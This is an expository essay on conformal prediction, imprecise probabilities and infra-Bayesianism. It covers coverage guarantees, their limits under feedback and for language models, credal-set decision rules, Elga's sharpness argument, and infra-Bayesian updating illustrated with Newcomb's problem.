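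A better score can make the sets smaller. For example, dividing each error by an estimate of how unpredictable the patient is gives narrow ranges for routine cases and wide ones for complicated cases. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to an option, so the set contains every option with a high enough probability.

### Exchangeability in place of a prior

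Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. It also holds for draws from an urn without replacement and for tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. A Bayesian would need a prior over the coin's possible biases, but any such prior gives every ordering of the same outcomes the same probability. So before seeing any data, she must agree that the conformal guarantee holds, whichever prior she picks. The method relies only on the exchangeability that all these priors share.

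The user's other assumptions go into the predictor and the score. As with Skeptic's weights in the betting game, a bad choice of either makes the results less informative, but the guarantee still holds.

Skeptic can also test whether the data are exchangeable. If they are, and there are no ties, each new score's rank among the scores so far is independent of the earlier ranks. Skeptic can bet that new scores will keep ranking near the top, as they would if hospital stays were getting longer. Ville's inequality again limits the risk of a false alarm.

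### Coverage on average and for one patient

The 90% is an average over both the calibration data and the new cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. A hospital that calibrates once relies on a single set of 99 scores, so its own coverage may differ from 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the patients are independent draws and no scores are tied, the share of future patients covered follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a hospital could easily get 87% coverage. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

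Coverage can also vary among patients. If 80% of patients are routine cases with 95% coverage and 20% are complicated cases with 70% coverage, the average is still 90%. A doctor with a complicated patient would be wrong to treat the reported range as 90% reliable. The hospital can guarantee 90% coverage within each group by calculating a separate cutoff from that group's past scores. But someone has to choose the groups, and each needs enough past cases, so the reference-class problem returns.

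Ideally, a 90% guarantee would hold for every exact description of a patient, which is called conditional coverage. When descriptions vary continuously, no exact description has a positive probability, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can then guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution.

To see why, choose any description and any absurd answer, such as a stay of 1,000 days. Suppose a second hospital is the same as the real one, except that with a tiny probability ε a patient has exactly this description and stays exactly 1,000 days. Everyone with this description there stays 1,000 days, so the method must include that answer at least 90% of the time. But the records of n past patients at the two hospitals differ with probability at most nε, so the method's chance of including 1,000 days for this description also differs by at most nε. Since ε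 can be as small as we like, that chance must be at least 90% at the real hospital too.

The same is true of every other answer. A method that ignores the data and reports all possible answers 90% of the time and none otherwise does equally well. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also derives the impossibility from the theory of statistical tests.

### Agents that change their own data

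An agent that acts usually breaks exchangeability, because its choices affect the data it sees later. Suppose the next protein a laboratory makes is always the one its model predicts will be most active. A protein can rank first because the model overestimates its activity, so the model's error on the chosen protein tends to be larger than its error on a randomly selected one.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton et al., 2024) shows that weighting the past scores can restore coverage in theory. Each score's weight is the probability that its data point came last, given the data points but not their order. With 100 exchangeable points, each weight is 1/100. Without exchangeability, finding a point's weight requires adding up the probabilities of all the orderings that put it last, then dividing by the total for all orderings. A hundred points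 have about 10^158 orderings, and the calculation requires the joint distribution of the data, which conformal prediction was supposed to do without.

The problem is easier when the agent affects only which cases appear. For example, a laboratory knows its own rule for choosing proteins, and the rule doesn't change how active any protein is. Prinster and colleagues derive practical methods for this setting, which kept their coverage in simulated protein design where existing methods failed.

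An agent's decisions can also change the outcomes it is trying to predict. For example, a bank's loan may make a borrower more or less likely to default. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study a predictor that its owner retrains until it best fits the data that result from its own use. They measure this feedback by L, a bound on how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the predictor. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score.

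If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee coverage at the stable point and also rule out any answers. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the actual default rate is 0.1 percentage points above the bank's forecast, and in the second it is 0.1 points below, with both rates kept between 0.1% and 99.9%. For any forecast, the two rates differ by at most 0.2 points, which a small sample can't detect. For a larger sample, the proof uses a smaller gap. But the only stable forecast is 99.9% in the first world and 0.1% in the second, so a prediction set that guarantees coverage in both worlds has to include both default and repayment.

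If L is below 1, coverage is possible but needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much when L is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when L is 0.9.

### Language models that see other answers

Prediction sets for language models can lose coverage even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) tested four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They calibrated the prediction sets on answers the models gave alone, with a coverage target of 90%. Then they showed the models the same kinds of questions with a made-up conversation containing six messages in which other models gave answers.

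Coverage was 90% when the models worked alone and about 94% when the messages disagreed or were all correct. When all six messages gave the same wrong answer, it fell to 74%. The drop was larger than average on questions where the correct answer had only just made it into the set. On these, coverage fell from 87% to 47% when Hu and Su combined the four models into a single predictor. Checking the questions would have revealed nothing unusual, because only the models' scores had changed.

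Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that when an agent works in many steps, calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration for the whole task, because errors at different steps are correlated. If each of ten steps has 90% coverage, all ten could be covered in 90% of runs, if the errors all fall in the same runs, or in none, if every run has exactly one error.

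### Adjusting the cutoff after each error

Online versions of conformal prediction drop exchangeability and aim only for the right error rate in the long run. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the approach. In a simple form, the predictor changes its cutoff q after every round:

new q = old q + η × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the truth and 0 otherwise, and η is a fixed step size. With a 10% allowance, each miss raises the cutoff by 0.9η and each success lowers it by 0.1η, so one miss balances nine successes.

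Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B. If q rises above B, the next set contains every answer and can't miss, so q falls. If q drops below 0, the next set is empty and must miss, so q rises. The cutoff q therefore stays within a range of width B + η. Its total change over T rounds is η × (number of misses − αT), so the number of misses stays within (B + η)/η of αT. If B is 1, η is 0.05 and α is 0.1, there will be between 979 and 1,021 misses in 10,000 rounds.

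This is the same error-correcting argument as in defensive forecasting, and Perdomo and Recht derive an online conformal method from it. The method makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the guarantee holds even if borrowers or drivers react to the predictions. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so a system that is right in 9,000 routine decisions and wrong in 1,000 dangerous ones meets a 90% target.

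Keeping the number of misses so close to its target can also make individual predictions worse. If a method covered every new case with exactly 90% probability, its number of misses in 10,000 independent rounds would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. To stay within 21 of the target, a method must sometimes make its sets too large or too small for 90% coverage. With a fixed step size and independent data, the chance of covering the next case keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%.

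*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted gap between the average error rate and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can stay within it on every sequence and still learn as fast as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent. A limit that shrinks faster necessarily slows learning. The paper's method uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

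An operator may need a guarantee that holds at every round, not just on average in the long run. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) proposes one for a language model that acts only when its score passes a threshold. The system runs a separate betting process, much like Skeptic's, against each candidate threshold and uses Ville's inequality to bound the risk of error at all rounds simultaneously.

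### Mathematical questions as a pool

Conformal prediction can be applied to mathematics if the questions are like draws from one pool. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a model should stop writing a multi-step solution. The method gives each partial solution a score that rises with every added step, and sets a cutoff using solutions already marked for errors. The model stops before the solution's score passes the cutoff. If the allowed error rate is 10%, at least 90% of the resulting solutions should contain no false step, as long as the new problems come from the same distribution as the marked ones.

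A short answer makes this target easier to meet. An earlier method, which removed doubtful steps from finished solutions, kept on average only 17% of the steps in one set of questions, and in many cases kept none. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output will include every correct step, though it may also include some false ones.

Each step is either correct or incorrect as a matter of logic, so the 90% refers to the random choice of problem. For example, if someone picks positions at random from the first million digits of pi, the set of digits from 0 to 8 will contain the digit at the chosen position about 90% of the time.

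This doesn't extend to the digit at position 10^50, because calibration needs similar questions with known answers. Open problems also tend to be harder than solved ones, so they aren't exchangeable with the problems available for calibration. The method can also give inconsistent answers to related questions, such as ruling out "false" for both a conjecture and its negation.

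## Sets of probabilities in place of a single prior

Conformal prediction doesn't require its users to choose a prior. An agent can also avoid that choice by keeping many priors at once. The philosopher Isaac Levi represented a person's beliefs by a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a complete set of ordinary probabilities.

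The main reason to use a set of probabilities is to distinguish ignorance from known even odds. Suppose one coin has landed heads about half the time in thousands of tosses, while nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be bent. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. With a set, every probability for heads on the first coin would be 1/2, but the probabilities for the second could range from 0 to 1. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability.

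Many people do treat the two cases differently. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite. Both make sense for an agent whose probability for blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and who follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value. With a $1 prize, the worst-case expected value is 33 cents for red and nothing for blue, but 67 cents for "blue or yellow" and 33 cents for "red or yellow".

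### Separate prices for buying and selling

The Dutch book argument for a single probability assumes that an agent names one price at which it will both buy and sell. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* describes how C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams dropped this assumption. Their agent might pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but sell it only for 70 cents or more. The agent need not trade at prices in between.

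The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on the highest buying price, which he called the lower prevision. It equals the lower expectation, the smallest expected value of the payoff over all distributions in the credal set. The lowest selling price is the largest expected value. Buying prices are coherent if they meet three conditions:

1. The price of a gamble is at least its smallest possible payoff.
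2. The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.
3. Multiplying a gamble's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number.

For a Bayesian, the second condition is an equality. Here the agent might pay at most 30 cents for a ticket on rain and at most 30 cents for a ticket on no rain, but it should pay up to $1 for the pair, because one of them is certain to win. Nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that meet these conditions, so an agent can avoid sure loss without having a single probability.

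A list of probability ranges can leave out part of what an agent believes. Wheeler's example is a tossed soup can that lands upright, upside down or on its side. He constructs two credal sets with matching ranges for each outcome. But a contract that pays $1 if the can lands on its side and costs $1 if it lands upside down has a highest expected value of 45 cents in one set and 35 cents in the other, so agents with these sets would sell it at different prices.

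To learn from evidence, the agent conditions every member of the set by Bayes' rule and drops any member that gave the evidence probability zero. Walley's generalized Bayes rule expresses this in terms of prices. Let f be the payoff of a gamble and G the evidence. The agent considers buying f for a price μ, on the understanding that the sale is off if G is false. Under a member p, this deal has an expected value of

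p(G) × (expected value of f given G − μ).

The new buying price is the μ that makes the lower expectation of the deal zero. If the lower probability of G is above zero, this μ is the smallest expected value the agent would get by conditioning each member of the set on G separately. Other rules exist for other kinds of sets, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) denies that any single operation should be called "the" update.

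### Three red balls in four draws

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), shows how such a set learns. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, returning each one before the next draw. A Bayesian often uses a beta prior for the share of red balls, which depends on two numbers. The first, t, is the initial probability of red, and the second, s, is the weight of that initial opinion, measured in draws. After r red balls in n draws, the probability that the next is red is

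(r + s × t) / (n + s).

Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the probability of red initially runs from 0 to 1. After 3 red balls in 4 draws, it is (3 + 2t)/6, which runs from 3/6 to 5/6. The width of the range after n draws is s/(n + s), so it falls from 1/3 after 4 draws to 1/50 after 98.

With more than two colours, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta, and the same formula holds for each colour. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) uses an example from Walley in which six draws from a bag of marbles give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sorts marbles into red and not red gives red a probability of 2/8 on the next draw. If she sorts them into red, blue and green, she gets 2/9. Walley's range is 1/8 to 3/8 in both cases, so his model avoids one way that redescribing the possibilities can change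 the answer.

Someone still has to choose s. With s = 1, the range after 3 red balls in 4 draws would be 3/5 to 4/5. The model also assumes exchangeability, so it can't detect that red and blue alternate. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes how machine learning researchers typically build the set from several trained predictors. The set's width then depends on which predictors they train.

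### Sets that never learn

If the set also includes every possible value of s, which might seem more impartial, it contains every beta prior and never narrows. For example, one member has s = 1,000,000 and t = 0.01. After 3 red balls in 4 draws, its probability of red is still 10,003/1,000,004, or about 1%. Another member with the same s and t = 0.99 stays at about 99%. For any number of draws, some members have an s so large that the draws barely change their probability of red. This problem is called belief inertia.

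It also arises with just two hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by a number that depends on the evidence. If the set of initial odds contains every positive number, multiplying them all by a thousand leaves the set unchanged.

Walley replied that we should expect a model of complete ignorance to yield nothing, and that nearly but not completely uninformative priors can still give reasonable results. For example, his own model with s = 2 starts with the full range of probabilities for the next draw, but it learns because none of its priors is very resistant to evidence. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, goes further and rejects the widest sets. Another proposal is to drop priors that gave the evidence a very low probability. This would remove many of the resistant ones, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

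These replies let the agent learn but give up some of the original motive for using sets. Levi's followers often say that the set should contain every distribution the evidence doesn't rule out. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a general problem for sets of this kind. If so, an agent that wants to learn must exclude some distributions before it has evidence against them, much as a Bayesian does when choosing a prior.

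### Three ways to choose

A Bayesian picks the option with the highest expected value, but the members of a credal set may disagree about which option that is. Three common rules deal with this disagreement in different ways:

- Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value.
- E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if at least one member ranks it first or equal first.
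- Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value according to every member.

The rules lead to different choices in an example by Teddy Seidenfeld, which Wheeler discusses. The probability of rain ranges from 30% to 70%, and the agent may take one of two tickets or 40 cents in cash.

| Option | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it stays dry | Expected value | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
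|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | $1 | $0 | 30 to 70 cents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dry ticket | $0 | $1 | 30 to 70 cents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cash | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents | Yes | No | Yes |

Maximin picks the cash because each ticket's expected value could be as low as 30 cents. E-admissibility excludes the cash and permits both tickets, because at least one ticket is worth 50 cents or more under every probability in the set. Maximality permits all three options. Neither ticket beats the cash under every probability in the set, since the rain ticket is worth less than the cash if the probability of rain is 30%, and the dry ticket is worth less if it is 70%.

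If the agent may toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, all three rules exclude the cash, because the toss has an expected value of 50 cents under every probability function in the set. The choice of rule therefore matters most when an agent can't hedge.

### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can make a credal set less precise, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. The agent knows nothing about a claim X, so the probability of X ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, and every member of the set treats X as independent of the coin. A reliable friend then tells the agent that either the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false.

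If a member of the set assigns X probability x, it assigns "heads and X" probability x/2 and "tails and not X" probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so its probability of heads given the match is (x/2)/(1/2) = x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's probability of heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the friend had reported a mismatch, the new probability would have been 1 − x, which covers the same interval.

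The philosopher Roger White considers this a sign that the theory is defective. The agent knows that its probability of heads will soon run from 0 to 1 whatever the friend says, so it seems strange to start at 1/2. Defenders reply that each member responds correctly. A match is strong evidence for heads to someone nearly sure of X, and strong evidence for tails to someone nearly sure that X is false. The agent also ends up with different beliefs in the two cases, even though the range for heads is the same. After a match, every member gives heads and X the same probability, while after a mismatch, each member's probabilities for heads and X add up to 1.

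The reply explains the wider range, but the wider range can still lead to worse choices. Suppose the agent can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Before the agent hears from the friend, the expected gain is 10 cents under every member of the set. After either message, the worst case is a loss of 40 cents, so a maximin agent will refuse the ticket. It would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to hear the message. A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid information that affects only its own choice. Under every member of the set, the agent would do better to decide in advance to buy the ticket and stick to that decision, and infra-Bayesianism changes the updating rule to make this possible. The value of information also depends on the agent's rule for choosing, so *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) calculates a separate value for each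 rule.

### Turning down a certain profit

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities. He imagines someone offering the agent two bets on rain in quick succession. The agent knows from the start that both are coming and that it will learn nothing about the weather in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
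- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a precise probability accepts A if its probability of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. But if the agent's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse both and so miss the guaranteed $5.

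Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 45%, but it is hard to see how evidence too vague to justify a precise probability could justify a precise price. The agent could drop the members of its set that disagree with its past choices, but then putting on a raincoat would make it more confident of rain. It could also plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects that B pays the same whether or not anyone offered A, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

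Maximin escapes the argument if the agent looks ahead. If the agent has accepted A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone has a worst-case expected value of −$5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B, whose worst-case expected value is −$7.50. The first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the agent accepts both bets. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended maximin against Elga's objection, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point. He added that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

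Defenders of the more permissive rules have other answers. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of choices. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that people with imprecise beliefs can accept a precise probability in order to act.

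Elga's argument counts more against choosing one bet at a time than against credal sets. The agent has four possible plans: accept both bets, accept only A, accept only B, or refuse both. Accepting both pays $5 more than refusing both whatever the weather, so none of the three rules permits refusing both if the agent chooses among whole plans. But the agent must then keep to its plan, and Elga's question of why it should remains open.

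### Scoring a range

It is also hard to reward someone for reporting a range of probabilities honestly. The Brier score is strictly proper for precise forecasts, meaning that a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects the best score by reporting exactly 70%. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no real-valued scoring rule has the corresponding property for sets of probabilities. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version of this result. If a rule makes honesty at least as good as any other report according to every member of the forecaster's set, it must give every forecast the same score.

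A simple case shows why. Suppose higher scores are better, and compare a report of "0% to 100%" with a report of "70%".

1. A completely ignorant forecaster must do at least as well by reporting "0% to 100%". This must hold according to every member of her set, including one that is certain of rain and one that is certain of dry weather. The wide report must therefore score at least as high as "70%" in both kinds of weather.
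2. A forecaster who believes 70% must expect to do at least as well by reporting "70%". But the wide report never scores lower, so this is possible only if the two reports score the same in both kinds of weather.

The same argument works for any other report that doesn't claim certainty, so a forecaster has nothing to gain from giving an informative one. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield uses related results to argue that, given some plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, anyone who judges beliefs by their accuracy must deny that evidence can require imprecise ones. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield propose a different account based on accuracy, in which it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise belief to a precise one, but never the reverse.

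Singh and colleagues get around the impossibility by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. She reports a range to the user, who then draws a random weight and uses it to average the two ends. The user acts on that average and gives her a share of the profit. If she reports her true range and the weight on the upper end is 1/4, the user acts on 55%. When she reports, she knows how the weight will be drawn but not what it will be. The method works because her own beliefs don't determine how to weight the two ends, so she judges her prospects by applying the user's weight to her true range. Only an honest report gives the right average for every possible weight, provided the user has a different best action for each probability.

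Calibration has a similar difficulty. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a series of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. A forecaster who says "20% to 40%" on 100 days is calibrated if it rains on 20 to 40 of them, but one who always says "0% to 100%" is calibrated whatever the weather. With precise forecasts, good scores and good calibration go together, but Singh and colleagues report that Fröhlich and Williamson found in 2024 that they can diverge for sets. Someone who wants useful ranges must therefore decide how much to reward narrow ones, as with conformal prediction sets.

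### Precise and imprecise beliefs in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has recently moved from philosophy journals to online essays about decisions with very long-term effects. *Should you go with your best guess?*, from January 2025, considers someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe. If she thought the two exactly equally probable, any new evidence should decide the matter, even an open letter for a pause growing from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The essay argues that such a small change shouldn't be enough. With a wide credal set it isn't, because after every member shifts slightly, a pause is still more likely to raise the risk according to some members and more likely to lower it according to others.

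The essay recommends maximality, and accepts that it permits very many actions when beliefs are very imprecise. It suggests choosing among the permitted actions for other reasons, such as a duty to address existing wrongs. It concedes that the exact ends of a range are arbitrary, but argues that a range is less arbitrary than a single number. One advantage of a range is that any ranking of options that holds for every probability in the range also holds for any narrower range inside it. Someone who is unsure where to draw the boundary can therefore draw it widely and see which conclusions still hold, although inertia limits how wide it can usefully be.

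In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton points out that nobody would take seriously a friend who put the chance of rain at 0.50496847. He concludes that most people already accept some imprecision and can only argue about how much. Commenters on his essay replied that a perfect reasoner's probability might be that precise, and that the extra digits sound silly mainly because they suggest a stable estimate and almost never affect a decision. This is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports one number over nearby ones.

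A forum post from July 2026, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's paper to dismiss the worry that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. Elga's concession about maximin makes his paper a weak basis for rejecting all imprecise beliefs. But the concession doesn't help the 2025 essay, because maximality still permits an agent to refuse both bets when they are offered one at a time. Supporters of maximality have to accept this or explain why the agent should follow a plan.

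### Assumptions that every member shares

A credal set makes an agent less dependent on any single prior, but someone still has to choose the set. For example, an agent unsure which universal machine to use could include the universal priors of all of them, but it would then never learn. For any finite record of observations, some machine has a very short program for a sequence that continues the record with a 1, and another has one for a sequence that continues it with a 0. The probability that the next symbol is 1 would therefore always range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across the set.

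A set of priors does not remove the need for realizability either. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states the usual interpretation, that the true distribution lies somewhere in the set. Suppose the agent who was sure that a fair coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time starts with a set of priors that give the 70% bias probabilities from 10% to 90%. After the same 55 heads in 100 tosses, updating any prior in the set gives odds of more than 500 to 1 in favor of the 70% bias, even though the coin is fair.

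The agent would do better to assume only that the chance of heads on each toss lies between 30% and 70% and may change from toss to toss. The set of processes that fit this assumption includes the fair coin and many processes that no one could describe in full. An agent can use such a set to express what it knows about one part of the world and leave the rest open. This is a useful step towards reasoning about a world larger than the agent, but the theory so far barely covers agents whose choices affect what they predict. Elga, for example, limits his argument to bets that don't influence their own outcomes, which excludes a baseball player's bet on a game he plays in.

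The theory also doesn't solve the problem of logical uncertainty. Every member of a credal set obeys the laws of probability, so every member gives the true digit of pi at position 10^50 a probability of 1, and the range is a single point. Advocates of imprecise probability usually attribute imprecision to weak evidence and hold that it would remain even with unlimited computing power, whereas a person who hasn't calculated the digit lacks only the computation.

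## Infra-Bayesianism and robust bandits

Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probabilities to describe how an agent could learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent values each policy at the expected reward it guarantees, whatever happens in the part left open.

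In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. If the remaining bits follow no pattern that a computer could generate, none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes the sequence. But the agent can still have the hypothesis "every other bit is 0", represented by the set of all probability distributions that make this certain. It can then learn to predict the bits that are always 0 without learning anything about the rest. The hope is that the world has enough simple regularities like this for an agent to manage without a complete model.

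### Betting against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the approach with a betting game. A player called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. Omega asks one of them. The other player may decline or answer, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what the other player will say.

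Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his answer has no bearing on the correct answer to the question he hears. He expects to be right half the time and to gain 5 cents a round, so he plays. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega can ask one he will get wrong. So he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega chooses. Whatever answers she plans to give, in one of these distributions Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever such a question exists. Her worst-case expected loss from playing is 47.5 cents, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by adding a hypothesis about Omega's tactics. Ingrid doesn't need to think of the tactics in advance, because she looks for the worst distribution separately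 for each policy.

Ingrid could do better if she chose each answer by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict. She would be right half the time however Omega chose, and would gain 5 cents a round. Diffractor and Vanessa nevertheless work with policies without private randomness, because a real random number generator may be biased, or something in the environment may be able to read it.

### Scale, distribution and offset

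A credal set is enough for a single decision, but an agent that learns as it goes needs a richer object. An affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. If f gives the reward for each history, the a-measure values it at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, normalized so that a reward of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a reward of 1 in every history is worth 1. Its lower expectation for f is the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives to f. A credal set is the special case in which every a-measure has scale 1 and offset 0.

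Suppose the agent now observes an event L. It updates in three steps:

1. For each a-measure, keep only the histories in which L happens. The scale shrinks in proportion to the probability of L.
2. Add to the offset the expected reward from the histories that L has ruled out.
3. Shift and stretch all the values by the same amounts, so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1.

A Bayesian would discard the ruled-out histories. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows why an agent that uses maximin has to keep their value. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

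- In COPY, the agent gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying what the coin shows earns an average of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better guarantee, 0.5, and no other plan has a higher one.

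Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent simply conditions each distribution on heads, either answer earns 1 or 0, depending on the environment. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. If it says "heads", its guarantee, as judged before the toss, falls to 0.25.

Under the infra-Bayesian update, each environment has a scale of 1/2 after heads. Its offset is what the agent would have earned after tails, multiplied by the probability of tails. The offset is 1/2 for COPY and 1/4 for REVERSE HEADS.

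| Answer after heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "Tails" | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/2 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Step 3 subtracts 1/4 from every value and doubles the result, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The same rule solves the dilation problem, in which a maximin agent refused a favorable 40-cent ticket on a fair coin landing heads after hearing whether the coin matched an unknown claim. An agent that plans to buy after either message gains 10 cents on average under every member of its credal set. If it planned to refuse after a match but buy after a mismatch, it could lose 20 cents on average, because when the claim is certainly true, a mismatch means that the coin landed tails. The agent therefore buys the ticket and no longer has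 a reason to pay to avoid the message.

To get this consistency, the agent gives up a Bayesian's ability to update its beliefs first and decide later what it wants, because the offsets depend on what it values and on what it would have done in the other branch. When an infradistribution contains only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so this difference disappears and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

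### Newcomb's problem

Omega reacts to what Ingrid is going to do, so the game already involves some self-reference. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In a version with small amounts, a transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box (one-boxing) and nothing if it expected the agent to take both (two-boxing). The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

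Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. It recommends two-boxing, because taking the transparent box adds $1 whatever the other box holds. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems of this kind. The agent compares whole policies. If the predictor is right with probability α, always one-boxing earns 10α dollars on average, and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1 dollars. One-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55. At 90% accuracy, it earns $9 and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

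This result does not depend on maximin. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. Any agent that compared policies using the same information would have made the same choice.

Infra-Bayesianism adds a way to turn such a problem into a hypothesis that a learning agent can hold alongside others. The original method was the "Nirvana trick". If the predictor is perfect, the hypothesis contains one environment for each possible prediction, and in each, an agent that acts against the prediction enters Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

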